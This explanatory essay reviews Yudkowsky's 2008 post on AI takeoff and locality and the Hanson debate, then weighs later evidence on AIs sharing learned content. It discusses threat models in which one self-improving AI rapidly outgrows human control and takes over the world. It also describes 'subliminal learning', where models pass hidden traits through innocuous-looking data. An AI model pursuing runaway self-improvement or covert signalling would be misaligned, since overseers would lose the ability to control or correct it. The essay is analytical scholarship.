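# Yudkowsky's "Permitted Possibilities, and Locality" (2008): which AI futures it allowed, and why it expected one project to pull ahead

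## The 2008 debate and the AI futures the post allowed or ruled out

"Permitted Possibilities, and Locality" is a blog post about how advanced artificial intelligence might arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist, published it on 3 December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog where he was debating the question with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky first lists the AI futures that his analysis allowed and those it ruled out. He then argues for what he called locality, the claim that if an AI starts to improve itself very fast, the gains will stay within that one AI or project rather than spread through the economy.

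The debate ran from mid-November to mid-December 2008. Hanson, a professor at George Mason University, approached AI through the economics of growth and innovation, while Yudkowsky treated it as a problem in the design of minds. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange in a book, along with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. Scott Alexander, who followed the posts as they appeared, recalled in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that thousands of blog readers watched the debate.

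Yudkowsky expected a "Foom", in which an AI rises very fast from modest ability to far beyond human ability by improving itself. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, rather than the years or decades most people had in mind. He remarked that most critics objected to the "fast" part of his claim, while Hanson objected to the "local" part.

Hanson had opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the main improvements to itself, and one day suddenly take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had the right ideas years before others, and a skilled team using its own tools to build better ones, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s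 and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He thought that minds, like cities, work well because a great many details are right, and that nobody should expect a single deep theory to make one suddenly far better than the rest.

Hanson also thought change could be fast. He counted three times when tools that improved one another had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy, and he took seriously the possibility of another. He expected it to begin with "ems", software emulations of particular human brains, and many parties to share in it. So the two men disagreed mainly about whether one AI would race ahead or a whole economy would speed up.

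### A loop that feeds itself

The lists rest on two posts from the preceding days, "Recursive Self-Improvement" of 1 December and Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) of 2 December. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI improves the processes it uses to make improvements. Suppose a programmer asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm, the AI can install the new one in itself and do the next job with a better mind.

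Yudkowsky used a bond as his example. An owner who spends the interest every year has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. The total grows in a straight line, y = mt, where t is the number of years and m is the yearly $10. An owner who uses each payment to buy more bonds also earns interest on the interest. Growth then depends on how much has already accumulated, so dy/dt = my, where m is now the interest rate, and the solution is the exponential curve y = e^(mt). If the bond cost $100, reinvesting brings total gains of $10, $21 and about $33 after one, two and three years, which is little more than the other owner receives. After thirty years, the total gain is about $1,645, compared with $300 for the owner who spent the interest.

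The bond alone doesn't establish what Yudkowsky needed, because economies already grow by compounding, and he granted that human knowledge has long grown roughly exponentially, with each discovery aiding later ones. But he argued that the brains doing the thinking stayed the same throughout. If the thinkers improve too, an exponential curve should become steeper still. He summed this up using Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power, saying it would be odd if the curve kept its shape once the improving computers were doing the research. An extreme version of the idea is dy/dt = e^y. Starting from zero, its solution is y = −ln(1 − t), which reaches infinity at t = 1. Yudkowsky said he did not mean this literally, only that nobody should expect the old curve to continue.

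He concluded that a process that feeds back into itself in this way should either peter out rapidly, as improvements fail to yield further improvements, or "go FOOM". He thought a gentle rise was unlikely because it would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

Yudkowsky's dividing line is a number, k, which he took from nuclear physics. In the pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, k was the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that went on to split another. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers. With the fifty-seventh layer, k was 1.0006, and the pile's neutron output doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky used k "metaphorically" for the average number of further improvements that one improvement sets off. If k is 0.5, one improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter,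 and the total, counting the first, never passes 2. If k is 0.9, the total never passes 10, but if k is 1 or more, it grows without limit.

But k alone does not determine the speed, which also depends on how long each round takes. Yudkowsky wrote in his own post that a sphere of plutonium in the state physicists call prompt critical can double its output in a tenth of a second, with the same k of 1.0006 that gave Fermi's reactor a doubling time of two minutes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research organisation Forethought, treats this "generation time" as the key quantity, and concludes that a period of faster-than-exponential progress would probably end when the generation time can shrink no further. A commenter under *Hard Takeoff* argued that m can take any value, so the equation does not separate fast from slow. If k were 1.1 and each round took three months,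 for example, the flow of improvements would double in a little under two years, which would count as a Foom by the definition of k but be only as fast as an ordinary boom.

*Why AI may not foom* raises a different objection to the choice between fizzling and exploding. A mind that runs out of quick insights can keep making progress through a slower, more exhaustive search, as people often do when they take time over a problem. Neither objection stops the self-improvement loop, but together they mean that "k above 1" gives sustained growth, and that "weeks or hours" needs a further argument about how quickly an AI can complete each round.

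### Three futures allowed, three excluded

Yudkowsky began his lists with what he considered the major nightmare scenario. In it, programmers who are good at finding tricks but understand intelligence only partly or not at all build a mind less intelligent but much faster than their own. It modifies itself in an ad hoc way, k passes 1, and it reaches the level of a very smart human. It then gains insight into how intelligence works, and the really fast part of the Foom begins.

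Yudkowsky also allowed a future in which researchers, rather than the AI itself, drive its improvement. They build a mind that performs a number of tasks very well but can't handle modifying itself, let alone AI theory, the understanding needed to design AI systems. Researchers raise its ability fairly smoothly, perhaps to that of an average human. He allowed this only if the AI was already using huge amounts of hardware or would gain little from more, since otherwise someone could set off a Foom just by adding a hundred times as much. He thought this future less likely but knew of no effect that ruled it out, and he said that it would count as a hit against him "to some degree". That admission is more interesting now because AI ability has since climbed a long way without self-improvement.

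The remaining permitted future was the one Yudkowsky wanted. In it, programmers with strong insight into intelligence build a Friendly AI, his name for an AI whose goals reliably stay good for humans as it improves itself. It makes only those changes to itself that it can prove are correct, or at least not catastrophic. The need for precision would slow such an AI down, while its builders' insight would speed it up. Yudkowsky could see no other way to aim narrowly enough.

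One future that Yudkowsky said "shouldn't happen" is an ad hoc self-improver that starts out stupid, reaches the level of a very smart human, and stops. He excluded it because he expected the slope of improvement in this region to be very steep. Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains and much the same layout, yet humans can do vastly more, so he saw no sign of diminishing returns on the way up to human intelligence and no reason for them to begin exactly there. Hanson replied that a factor of four was far from enough to show that natural selection had not hit diminishing returns. A commenter under Yudkowsky's *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008) brought up bottlenose dolphins, whose brains are about as large as ours and twice the size of other dolphins' but give them no enormous advantage. Yudkowsky's argument relies heavily on a single favourable case,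 the human one.

Yudkowsky also ruled out a future in which programmers push a barely self-modifying AI up to human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then slightly beyond, without the AI ever gaining insight into its own workings or undergoing an intelligence explosion. This extends the researcher-driven future he permitted, and the boundary between the two falls somewhere between an average human and a very smart one. The reason, given in *Hard Takeoff*, is that he expected a sharp jump once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. His test for this was whether the AI could rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook in the field. It seemed to him nearly contradictory for an AI to be smarter than its designers but unable to do their job.

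The last future Yudkowsky ruled out was aimed at Hanson. It has a large and varied population of AIs rather than a single AI that does everything humans do. Each is at or above human level in the field its makers trained it for, with something like common sense inside that field and not much outside it. No single AI is more competent than any one human, though all of them together may be. They trade knowledge and even skills. The AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy go through a Foom together, which looks like ordinary compound growth with a much shorter doubling time. The benefits reach trade partners and suppliers around the world, including existing humans and companies, though perhaps as a shrinking share. Yudkowsky rejected this future mainly because he thought AIs of different designs would find it very hard to trade what they had learned.

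Yudkowsky said this scenario was his guess at what Hanson considered most likely for AI, and warned that he might "well be criticizing a straw misrepresentation". He added that Hanson had done the same to him. The guess also left out what Hanson cared about most in his own view, the arrival of ems before other human-level AI. So refuting this scenario would rule out only one version of shared growth, and Hanson could still keep most of his position.

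### Allowed or prohibited

Yudkowsky explained the method six days later in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. He tried to ask whether each possibility "is allowed to happen" or is "prohibited", rather than what will happen, because he thought that the future is hard to predict and that anyone who seems to have strong information about most of it has probably made a mistake. Picturing several outcomes also gives some protection against putting all one's confidence in a single story. An argument with several branches is less persuasive because it looks long and tentative, although "A or B or C" is always at least as probable as any one of the three.

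To justify ruling out some takeoff speeds, Yudkowsky offered what he called an antiprediction, a claim that sounds startling but assumes very little. His example was an Australian who, when asked about his chances in a new national lottery, said, "Fifty-fifty, either I win or I don't." The man gave winning and losing equal probability, when he should have given equal probability to each of the millions of possible combinations of balls. "You won't win" therefore only sounds like a bold forecast. Yudkowsky thought that people make the same mistake about AI when they treat "about as fast as humans can follow" as one of two or three natural options, when it is a narrow band in a huge range of possible speeds.

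Yudkowsky argued that an AI running on 2 GHz processors, if it Fooms at all, will probably do so in fewer than 10^15 sequential operations or in more than 10^19, because the gap between these "isn't all that wide a target". At two billion operations a second, those limits correspond to about six days and about 160 years. In the slow case, some faster AI would get there first.

Yudkowsky called this a "pretty naive version" of the story, and it is, because the result depends on the range of timescales over which one spreads the probability. He mentioned the range from the Planck time, the shortest physically meaningful interval, to the age of the universe. That is about 61 powers of ten, of which the four on a human scale make up about 7%. But no AI can Foom in less time than its processor takes to perform one operation. Starting the range there cuts it to about 27 powers of ten and raises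 the human-scale share to 15%. Any further knowledge about how much work self-improvement takes will change the share again. For example, a commenter under *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that humans do all the early work on an AI, possibly for many years, and that even afterwards it relies on the human economy to build its parts. If that is right, the process starts on human timescales, and the comparison with a lottery ticket is much weaker.

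The same commenter had asked how Yudkowsky could disclaim quantitative prediction and still call a gradual takeoff unlikely. He answered that these are separate problems. One can estimate the size of the "keyhole" an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing the asteroid's exact path, and he was only saying that AI "will not hit the human timescale keyhole". This is a fair reply unless something steers the path toward the target, which was the commenter's complaint. Hanson quoted the keyhole passage on 4 December and compared it with the "hockey-stick" plans of dot-com companies, which showed sales growing slowly and then soaring.

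### Which abstractions to trust

Hanson's deeper objection was to Yudkowsky's concepts themselves. In "Test Near, Apply Far", published the same day as Yudkowsky's lists, he argued that new theories are much too easy to invent, so people should test them "near", where there is plenty of data, before applying them to anything "far". For example, someone who proposes a new kind of matter to explain the great voids in the distant universe should first ask where that matter might be found nearby. In his view, growth economics had passed such a test because hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking its models against data and against each other, but cascades, recursion and k, as applied to minds, had not.

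Yudkowsky immediately asked how this rule would have coped with the arrival of human intelligence, using only ideas that someone could have tested beforehand. Hanson conceded that observers at the time might well not have had enough to go on. Since they were debating the same sort of event, the arrival of a new kind of intelligence, his concession shows that the rule can fail where it is needed, though not that untested ideas would have done better.

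"Underconstrained Abstractions" gave the longer answer the next day. Yudkowsky argued that past data usually fit several abstractions equally well, and that their predictions differ only when they are applied to something new. Moore's Law might describe computing power as a function of time, of investment in factories and research (with diminishing returns), or of the effort of researchers who think at a certain speed. All three fit the past data, but they give different predictions for what happens when the researchers themselves run on the latest chips.

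Yudkowsky made the same criticism of growth theory. In one well-known model, new ideas arise from combinations of old ones. Taken three at a time, ten ideas give 120 combinations and a hundred give 161,700, so there are soon far more ideas than people to explore them. He observed that the model's results depend only on this surplus of ideas. The historical data may support the surplus, but they don't show whether ideas really come from combining other ideas.

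In the comments, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed whether Moore's Law would have continued at the same pace if a 1970 computer could have run a human-equivalent researcher in real time. Hanson pointed to his own paper on economic growth with machine intelligence, which used one of the simplest standard models. Yudkowsky objected that the model made labour cheaper but left out minds that think faster. Hanson said that economists normally start with a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their speed. Yudkowsky replied that the two are not interchangeable. He argued that with chips a hundred times faster, one can run a hundred times as many researchers, the same researchers a hundred times as fast, or any mixture, and will choose whatever works best, so the effect must be at least as strong as speeding up time a hundredfold. Hanson conceded that a model could reasonably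 treat workers' speed separately.

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on the narrow point. Hanson's model also needed new assumptions to reach the case in dispute, and he never stated how many such additions make a tested abstraction untested. But underconstraint is a problem for both men's arguments. The record of human evolution fits "no diminishing returns up to the human level", and it also fits explanations that credit mostly language or culture.

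Neither side in this dispute can test its theory directly, so it helps that Yudkowsky listed what may and may not happen, which makes clear in advance what would count as a mistake. If an AI improves itself up to the level of a very smart human and stalls there, or if a trading economy of specialised AIs grows together for decades, he was wrong and could not easily deny it. But he gave no time limits, so a defender can always maintain that smooth growth is only the stretch before the explosion. "The level of a very smart human" is also hard to apply to a system that is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others.

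The lists also put unlikely permitted futures beside likely ones, and apart from the remark about a hit against him, Yudkowsky didn't indicate how likely each one was. One commenter under *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* complained that when people told him other outcomes were possible, he kept replying with arguments that Foom was possible, as though these proved it inevitable. Another put the chance of a single AI suddenly taking over the world at under 1%, and added that even 1% would be serious. Further down, a commenter who signed as Unknown predicted that someone would build a superintelligent AI without any attention to Friendliness and that the world would not end. Yudkowsky took $10 from Unknown and promised to pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if that happened. Taken at face value, the stakes imply that he put the chance of that outcome at about 1% or less.

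## Whether specialised AIs could trade what they learn

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky objected to the idea of a trading economy of AIs because trade between different designs would be difficult, and because he doubted that an AI could have humanlike skill in one field and little ability outside it.

### An economy that makes only toasters

Yudkowsky compared the human mind to an economy because its specialised parts pass information to one another, as on a production line. He did not mean that it contains selfish agents. Each human ability is the final product of this hidden work, so an AI with humanlike performance in only one field would be like a world economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

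Yudkowsky accepted that a program like Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, can outdo humans in a narrow and inhuman way. But in jobs such as biology research, people form new hypotheses, plan far ahead and draw on several fields at once. He expected that an AI able to replace a human in one such job could also learn many others.

AI has mostly developed as this argument suggests. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026), Huang, Xu and colleagues tested six language models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families on simulated household tasks, spreadsheets, software repair, web search and the use of software tools. GPT-5.4 scored 69% on the household tasks, 68% on software repair and 37% on spreadsheets.

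Yudkowsky later claimed more credit than this. He said that Hanson had not expected anything like GPT-3, an early general-purpose language model, and that he himself had pointed out in the debate that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". The blogger 1a3orn, who scored both men's predictions in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), searched the debate for this argument and could not find it. The debate does include the toaster passage, but there Yudkowsky predicts only that a humanlike AI will be broad, not that a simple design will be enough to make it broad.

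Being general doesn't rule out trade, though. Most people could have learned many different jobs, but they specialise because nobody has time to learn everything. General AIs may also have something to offer each other. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) found only limited overlap between the questions that different language models answered correctly, even when their overall accuracy was similar. So the toaster argument counts against AIs that can do only one job, and Yudkowsky needed his other objection to show that general AIs wouldn't trade.

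### Two AIs and an apple

That objection concerns what Yudkowsky called cognitive content, meaning what a mind has already learned and processed, such as concepts and habits of attention, rather than raw data. A chess program in 2008 could load raw data, such as a database of past games, but nobody sold a standard package of concepts that a programmer could plug into a new AI. Programmers found it easier to give each program example data and let it do all the learning itself.

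To explain why AIs might struggle to trade what they learn, Yudkowsky imagined two AIs with the same source code that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further knowledge on it. Suppose one learns that apples bruise when they fall. This new knowledge connects its own symbols for apples, falling and bruising. The other AI also has an apple concept, but may have stored it in a different form or place, so a copy of the connection would point to nothing or to the wrong thing. Yudkowsky described their thoughts as "effectively written in a different language".

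The two AIs can begin to solve this by looking at the same apple at the same time. Each can then match the concept active in its own mind with the one active in the other's, and after enough matches they have a common vocabulary. But even AIs with identical code would need a special language to share knowledge.

Different designs make the problem worse, because the two AIs may not have matching kinds of concepts. Yudkowsky looked over the designs researchers proposed at conferences on artificial general intelligence, and thought it would take an immense amount of work to let any two of them exchange even plain facts about the world. He expected sharing to get harder before it got easier as AIs grew more sophisticated. Cheaper computing would also make it more attractive to share the data and repeat the learning rather than transfer what was learned. He therefore expected AIs to do their own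 mental work, which would help keep any gains local.

Yudkowsky allowed an exception for AIs of a single design whose makers deliberately build them to trade content. He also thought translation difficulties were unlikely to stop superintelligences from trading it in the long run.

The evidence from 2008 is weaker than the thought experiment. There was no market in cognitive content, but the programs of the time had also learned very little that another program could have used. The lack of a market therefore doesn't show whether such content was hard to trade or there was just too little of it worth trading.

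### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered three days later in "Shared AI Wins". He argued that almost every new technology first comes in many different styles and then converges on the one that later seems obvious. He gave steam-powered cars and pneumatic tube mail as examples of styles that lost. People gradually learn what works, and popular approaches become entrenched because users benefit from doing what others do. Those who stay with odd standards tend to be marginalised. He thought the designs at AI conferences were incompatible because visionaries neglect compatibility, and that commercial developers try much harder to achieve it.

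Hanson also argued that AI would need a great deal of content as well as a good architecture. He argued that nobody could build a working cell, ecosystem or developed economy by feeding raw data into the right structure, and he called the hope of building AI that way "pure fantasy". He added that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share enough standards to accumulate improvements.

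His example was Cyc, a project in which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat and his team wrote down common knowledge by hand. Cyc stores a fact such as "Bob works as an engineer" as a relation between two entries, and an inference engine reasons from long chains of these facts. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes what both men wrote about Cyc earlier in the debate. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats. Yudkowsky thought it contained almost no knowledge to import. As a test, he suggested replacing all the English names in an AI with random labels to see what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but Cyc would keep only a little counting and logic.

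In the comments on "Shared AI Wins", Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby gets raw data, data preprocessed by its parents, or standardised data. Hanson answered that a baby gets raw data, but also inherits a good architecture and a lot of genetic information about which patterns to expect, and that its parents then direct its attention and tell it many things. Yudkowsky said he pictured an AI similarly, with less built in at the start, although its makers could not leave out basic logic or Bayes' rule, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence. Hanson agreed that they should include these if they could, but thought that this would not get them very far and that the AI would still have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

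This exchange brought the two men closer to agreement than their posts suggest. Both accepted that a mind needs some built-in structure and a great deal of learning, but they disagreed about how much of that learning an AI could do without help.

### How the predictions have fared

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn judged each prediction by asking whose followers would have been more surprised by later events. Yudkowsky won easily on Cyc, since modern AI systems don't need to import anything from it. By 2011, Hanson had conceded that Cyc might hold too little information or have it in the wrong format.

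1a3orn called Hanson "the clear winner" on whether AIs could exchange cognitive content. Most AI now uses neural networks, and one design, the transformer, is very common. Developers routinely reuse what one network has learned about images or language in another system. They can also combine two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns.

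1a3orn left open whether inherited human content matters more than architecture. In 2017, the Go program AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his view. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for narrow tools to progress quickly without content. Language models bear more directly on the question because they are far more general than a Go program, and they are evidence for Hanson's view because they train on a significant fraction of everything people have written. But he was wrong about the form of that content, which turned out to be ordinary text instead of hand-coded logic.

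Several readers disputed the verdict on whether AIs could exchange content. One thought it "approximately impossible" for two language models to exchange knowledge, except by training one on the other's outputs, and said that developers nearly always train new models from scratch. Another replied that averaging weights works for language models too, if the models share a starting point and early training. The first reader answered that the vast majority of language models don't meet this condition.

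### Models with a common starting point

Where models do share a starting point, developers routinely pass on learned content by copying weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the leading site for publishing open models. One IBM base model had 146 derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it reuses another model's weights, not just its architecture or code, so the models in these family trees inherit learned content.

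Copying avoids the apple problem without solving it. Yudkowsky's two AIs had the same code but learned everything separately, whereas derivatives of one model start with the same concepts in the same places. Sharing between them is therefore much easier than he expected it to be, even for AIs of a single design.

Alex Cloud and colleagues described a stranger kind of transfer, "subliminal learning", in *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues used much the same design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Nief's group instructed a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and filtered out any answer that contained anything else. They trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it to name its favourite animal. The student sometimes picked up the teacher's preference, although it had seen only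 numbers. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that started from independent random weights.

A fondness for cats isn't useful knowledge, but the experiment is a good test of the apple argument because the numbers don't mean "cat" in any language the models share. If the numbers affect only a student built like the teacher, then the teacher's content is in something like a private code.

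The effect is fragile. When Nief and colleagues tested a preference for wolves, the student's answers mentioned wolves 50% of the time if the test used the same opening instruction as the training. Without that instruction, the figure was 13%, compared with 9% before any training. The effect disappeared when they retrained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect was typically absent under full retraining. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found it in a fully retrained small model, so the effect depends heavily on the details of training.

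Tang and colleagues also tested how much the shared starting point matters. They counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a control group, and measured how large the increase was in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
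| Pythia models with different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not strictly necessary, but without one the hidden signal is much weaker.

When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, instead of from lists of numbers, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of the transfer came through the probabilities of animal names. In one test with two Pythia models of different sizes, excluding those names removed almost all of it. The words that both models had learned from human text seem to have served as the common vocabulary that Yudkowsky's AIs lacked.

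### Translating between designs

Researchers have also tried to translate one model's internal states directly into another's. A simple case is text encoders, which turn a passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two encoders can give the same passage unrelated numbers, much as in the apple example. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator between encoders without showing it the same passage encoded both ways. For the encoders GTR and Granite, comparing the raw numbers was no better than chance at picking out the other encoder's version of a passage from 8,192 candidates. After translation, the right match ranked first 99% of the time.

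This is a serious problem for the apple argument. Yudkowsky's AIs had to look at the same apple, but the encoders only needed to have processed similar kinds of text, because passages relate to one another in similar ways in both encoders. But when Jha and colleagues tested their translators, trained on search questions and encyclopedia answers, on medical records, many found the right match less than 15% of the time.

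Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for the fact that larger networks can look alike by chance. Most of the evidence that networks converge on one overall representation then disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in the distances between them. For example, two networks might both place apples near pears, but at different distances.

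As a language model reads, it builds a record of the text, called a key-value cache, which it uses when it writes. Fu and colleagues trained a small network to convert one model's cache and merge it into another's, without changing either model. Average accuracy was 6.4–14.2% higher than for the models alone, and about 3.1–5.4% higher than when one model sent the other a written message. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) translated caches among Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. With a translated cache, the receiving models reached 95% of the accuracy they had when they read the text themselves.

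These methods need a trained translator. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) managed without one, but only between models whose caches have the same dimensions, and it tested only models that split text into the same units. So Yudkowsky was right that different designs need a special language between them, but creating one has taken far less work than he expected.

The transfer in these experiments is still limited. A cache holds the representation one model computed from a particular text, and the receiving model's weights stay the same, so it learns nothing lasting from the exchange.

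### Skills in writing, and distillation

Lasting skills do pass between AIs of different designs, mostly as text. AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, can use "skill" files containing written instructions for a type of task. Huang and colleagues had models write such files from records of an agent's successes and failures, then gave the files to that agent. Performance improved in 75% of the combinations they tried and fell in 25%. GPT-5.4's spreadsheet score rose by 4.3 points with a file it had written itself, but by 14.7 points with one written by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model from a rival company.

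*SKILL-DISCO* (2026) reports a similar result. A library of skills made with GPT-4o helped all six models that used it, without any changes. One small Qwen model using the library succeeded at 98.5% of household tasks, slightly more than GPT-4o's 96.3%.

Written skills can fail to transfer for reasons similar to the apple problem. *Skill Transfer* (2026) found that weak agents get less from a skill because they leave out steps that a strong agent supplies without being told. *WikiSkill* (2026) found that some skills capture general procedures, while others capture workarounds that suit one model and can harm another. Even so, models have shared knowledge well enough in human language, which they learned from large amounts of human text, and this supports Hanson.

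Distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, goes further because it changes the student's weights. It works across designs because the student needs only the outputs. This partly matches what Yudkowsky expected, since each AI gets data and does its own learning. But the data are another AI's finished answers, which are closer to preprocessed content than to a database of chess games. Locality depends mainly on whether an advance in one AI reaches others, and distillation can spread it even if the leading developer objects.

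In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), cited a US official who said that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Even if it is only one factor, rival projects learn more from each other's AIs than Yudkowsky's argument would suggest, although this is closer to copying than to trade.

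## Whether self-improvement stays inside one project

A Foom depends on improvements to the AI itself, so Yudkowsky had to show that these improvements would not spread either. "Permitted Possibilities, and Locality" extended his argument about concepts to source code. He thought an AI would find it far easier to change its own code than to sell the change to "a friend who happens to be written on different source code".

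### A dilemma about trading improvements

Yudkowsky accepted that abstract insights are easier to transfer between AIs than code. If an AI invents a better general algorithm for something that many minds do, other AIs might pay well for it. But a buyer with a different design must understand what the algorithm is for, why the new version is better and how to build it into its own code. An AI that can do all this can do AI theory, and Yudkowsky expected the fastest part of a Foom to begin once an AI could do that.

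As long as AIs can't do AI theory, those with different designs will struggle to trade improvements. Once an AI can do it, that AI should take off before it has many trading partners. In both cases, the AI that makes an improvement keeps it, along with the further improvements it leads to (the "compound interest"). A trading economy could emerge only if many AIs learned AI theory before any of them took off.

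Yudkowsky concluded that self-improvements "will definitely stay put, not spread", but only if AI projects have "completely incommensurable architectures", which he thought they did in 2008. Many developers now use the transformer, so this condition mostly fails, and the dilemma can't depend on it.

The argument also leaves out humans. Human researchers can already do AI theory, so they can read about an improvement to one AI, work out why it helps and build it into another without either AI having to understand it. Improvements also spread between projects when an engineer changes jobs or a company publishes its code. Yudkowsky observed that only a few algorithms come into general use, but a few may be enough if they are the ones that matter most.

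These human channels would fail in a Foom that lasted days, because nobody could write up, read and rebuild each improvement in time. They might also fail if an AI changed itself in ways that people couldn't follow. But if each round of improvement takes months, people can keep up. The other half of the dilemma also depends on speed. Several projects might build AIs that can do AI theory within a few months of one another, and the first pulls ahead for good only if it can improve a great deal in those months. So the dilemma can establish locality only if the Foom is fast.

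Yudkowsky later took very seriously the risk that people would leak or steal a project's work. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat from September 2021, he complained that AI researchers earn prestige by giving more and more away: first an announcement, then a paper, then the code, then the model itself. If 150 people at a company knew its key ideas, he expected that some would talk about their work with outsiders over a beer and that foreign governments would steal the code. He thought somebody else would build artificial general intelligence between three months and two years after the first project did. He was mainly describing leaks before a takeoff, so this is compatible with a local Foom. But it means the leader may have several rivals close behind when the Foom begins.

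### Hanson's case against a runaway leader

In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", Hanson imagines a company that studies many models of demand for its product. Nearly all of them show either very slow growth, which would lose most of a million-dollar investment, or very fast growth, which would bring in billions. The company concludes that it is a great investment even if fast growth has only a 0.1% chance. Hanson objects that very few million-dollar investments have ever earned billions, however many models show that they could.

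Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google exist, so no universal law of diminishing returns prevents such growth. He added that much of what slows human economies, such as poor incentives and regulation, would not apply inside a single mind. Hanson said he had never denied that things sometimes explode. He also thought diminishing returns had a more basic cause, that people take the easiest gains first.

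Hanson and Yudkowsky then disagreed about what counts as recursion. Hanson used the word for any case in which one kind of growth makes another kind easier, and he pointed out that this happens often in economies. For example, cheaper transport allows larger markets and more specialised firms, some of which then improve transport. Yudkowsky called such chains "cascades" and kept "recursion" for a new loop that connects the final output of a process to the design of whatever started it, as would happen when minds, which evolution had made, began making minds themselves. Hanson answered that his transport example had a new loop too.

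Yudkowsky's definition of recursion captures a real difference, since better roads don't make road engineers smarter. But a feedback loop can meet his definition and still be weak. It can also run through many companies that copy one another, so proof that AI growth is recursive would not show that it stays inside one project.

Hanson thought locality depended on how well information spreads. He expected the next jump in economic growth to be worldwide unless the barriers to sharing information resembled those between humans and chimpanzees more than those that slowed the spread of farming and industry.

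In "Wrapping Up", on 7 December, Hanson called locality "the real sticking point" and traced it to the balance between architecture, a system's most important and least modular features, and content, its many small modular ones. He argued that if AIs improve mostly by adding content, and developers follow common standards, the whole industry can grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead. To get far ahead, a project would need a long series of powerful architectural insights. Hanson imagined twenty, each doubling the system's effectiveness and so helping the project find the next. He considered the total gain of 2^20, or about a million, "nowhere near enough". In AI research he had seen only endless variations on a few old designs, in systems that had too little content.

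Yudkowsky set out the opposite view on 11 December, in "What I Think, If Not Why". He held that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture consists mostly of deep insights. He thought a well-designed mind would need so little data that a small group of programmers could teach it at first, and that it could later learn from the large supply of data online. Language models instead combine a fairly simple architecture with an enormous amount of content. This favours Hanson on locality, because rival companies can use much the same design and collect much of the same text.

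### How much growth, and how fast

Hanson guessed in "What Core Argument?" (10 December) that Yudkowsky's AI would have to increase its capability, meaning something like its economic output, by a factor of more than 10^20 in roughly a week. He called this sixty doublings, but 10^20 is closer to 66, or one every two and a half hours. He reasoned that because there are nearly ten billion humans, an AI able to take over the world must be about 10^10 times as capable as one human, and that it would presumably start out far less capable than one.

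Yudkowsky said that this misread him. He doubted that an AI would improve by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, except perhaps at the very end, once it had nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules). He expected people to take some years to push an AI to the critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and by more afterwards. The next day he added that a Foom lasting two years would still support his argument.

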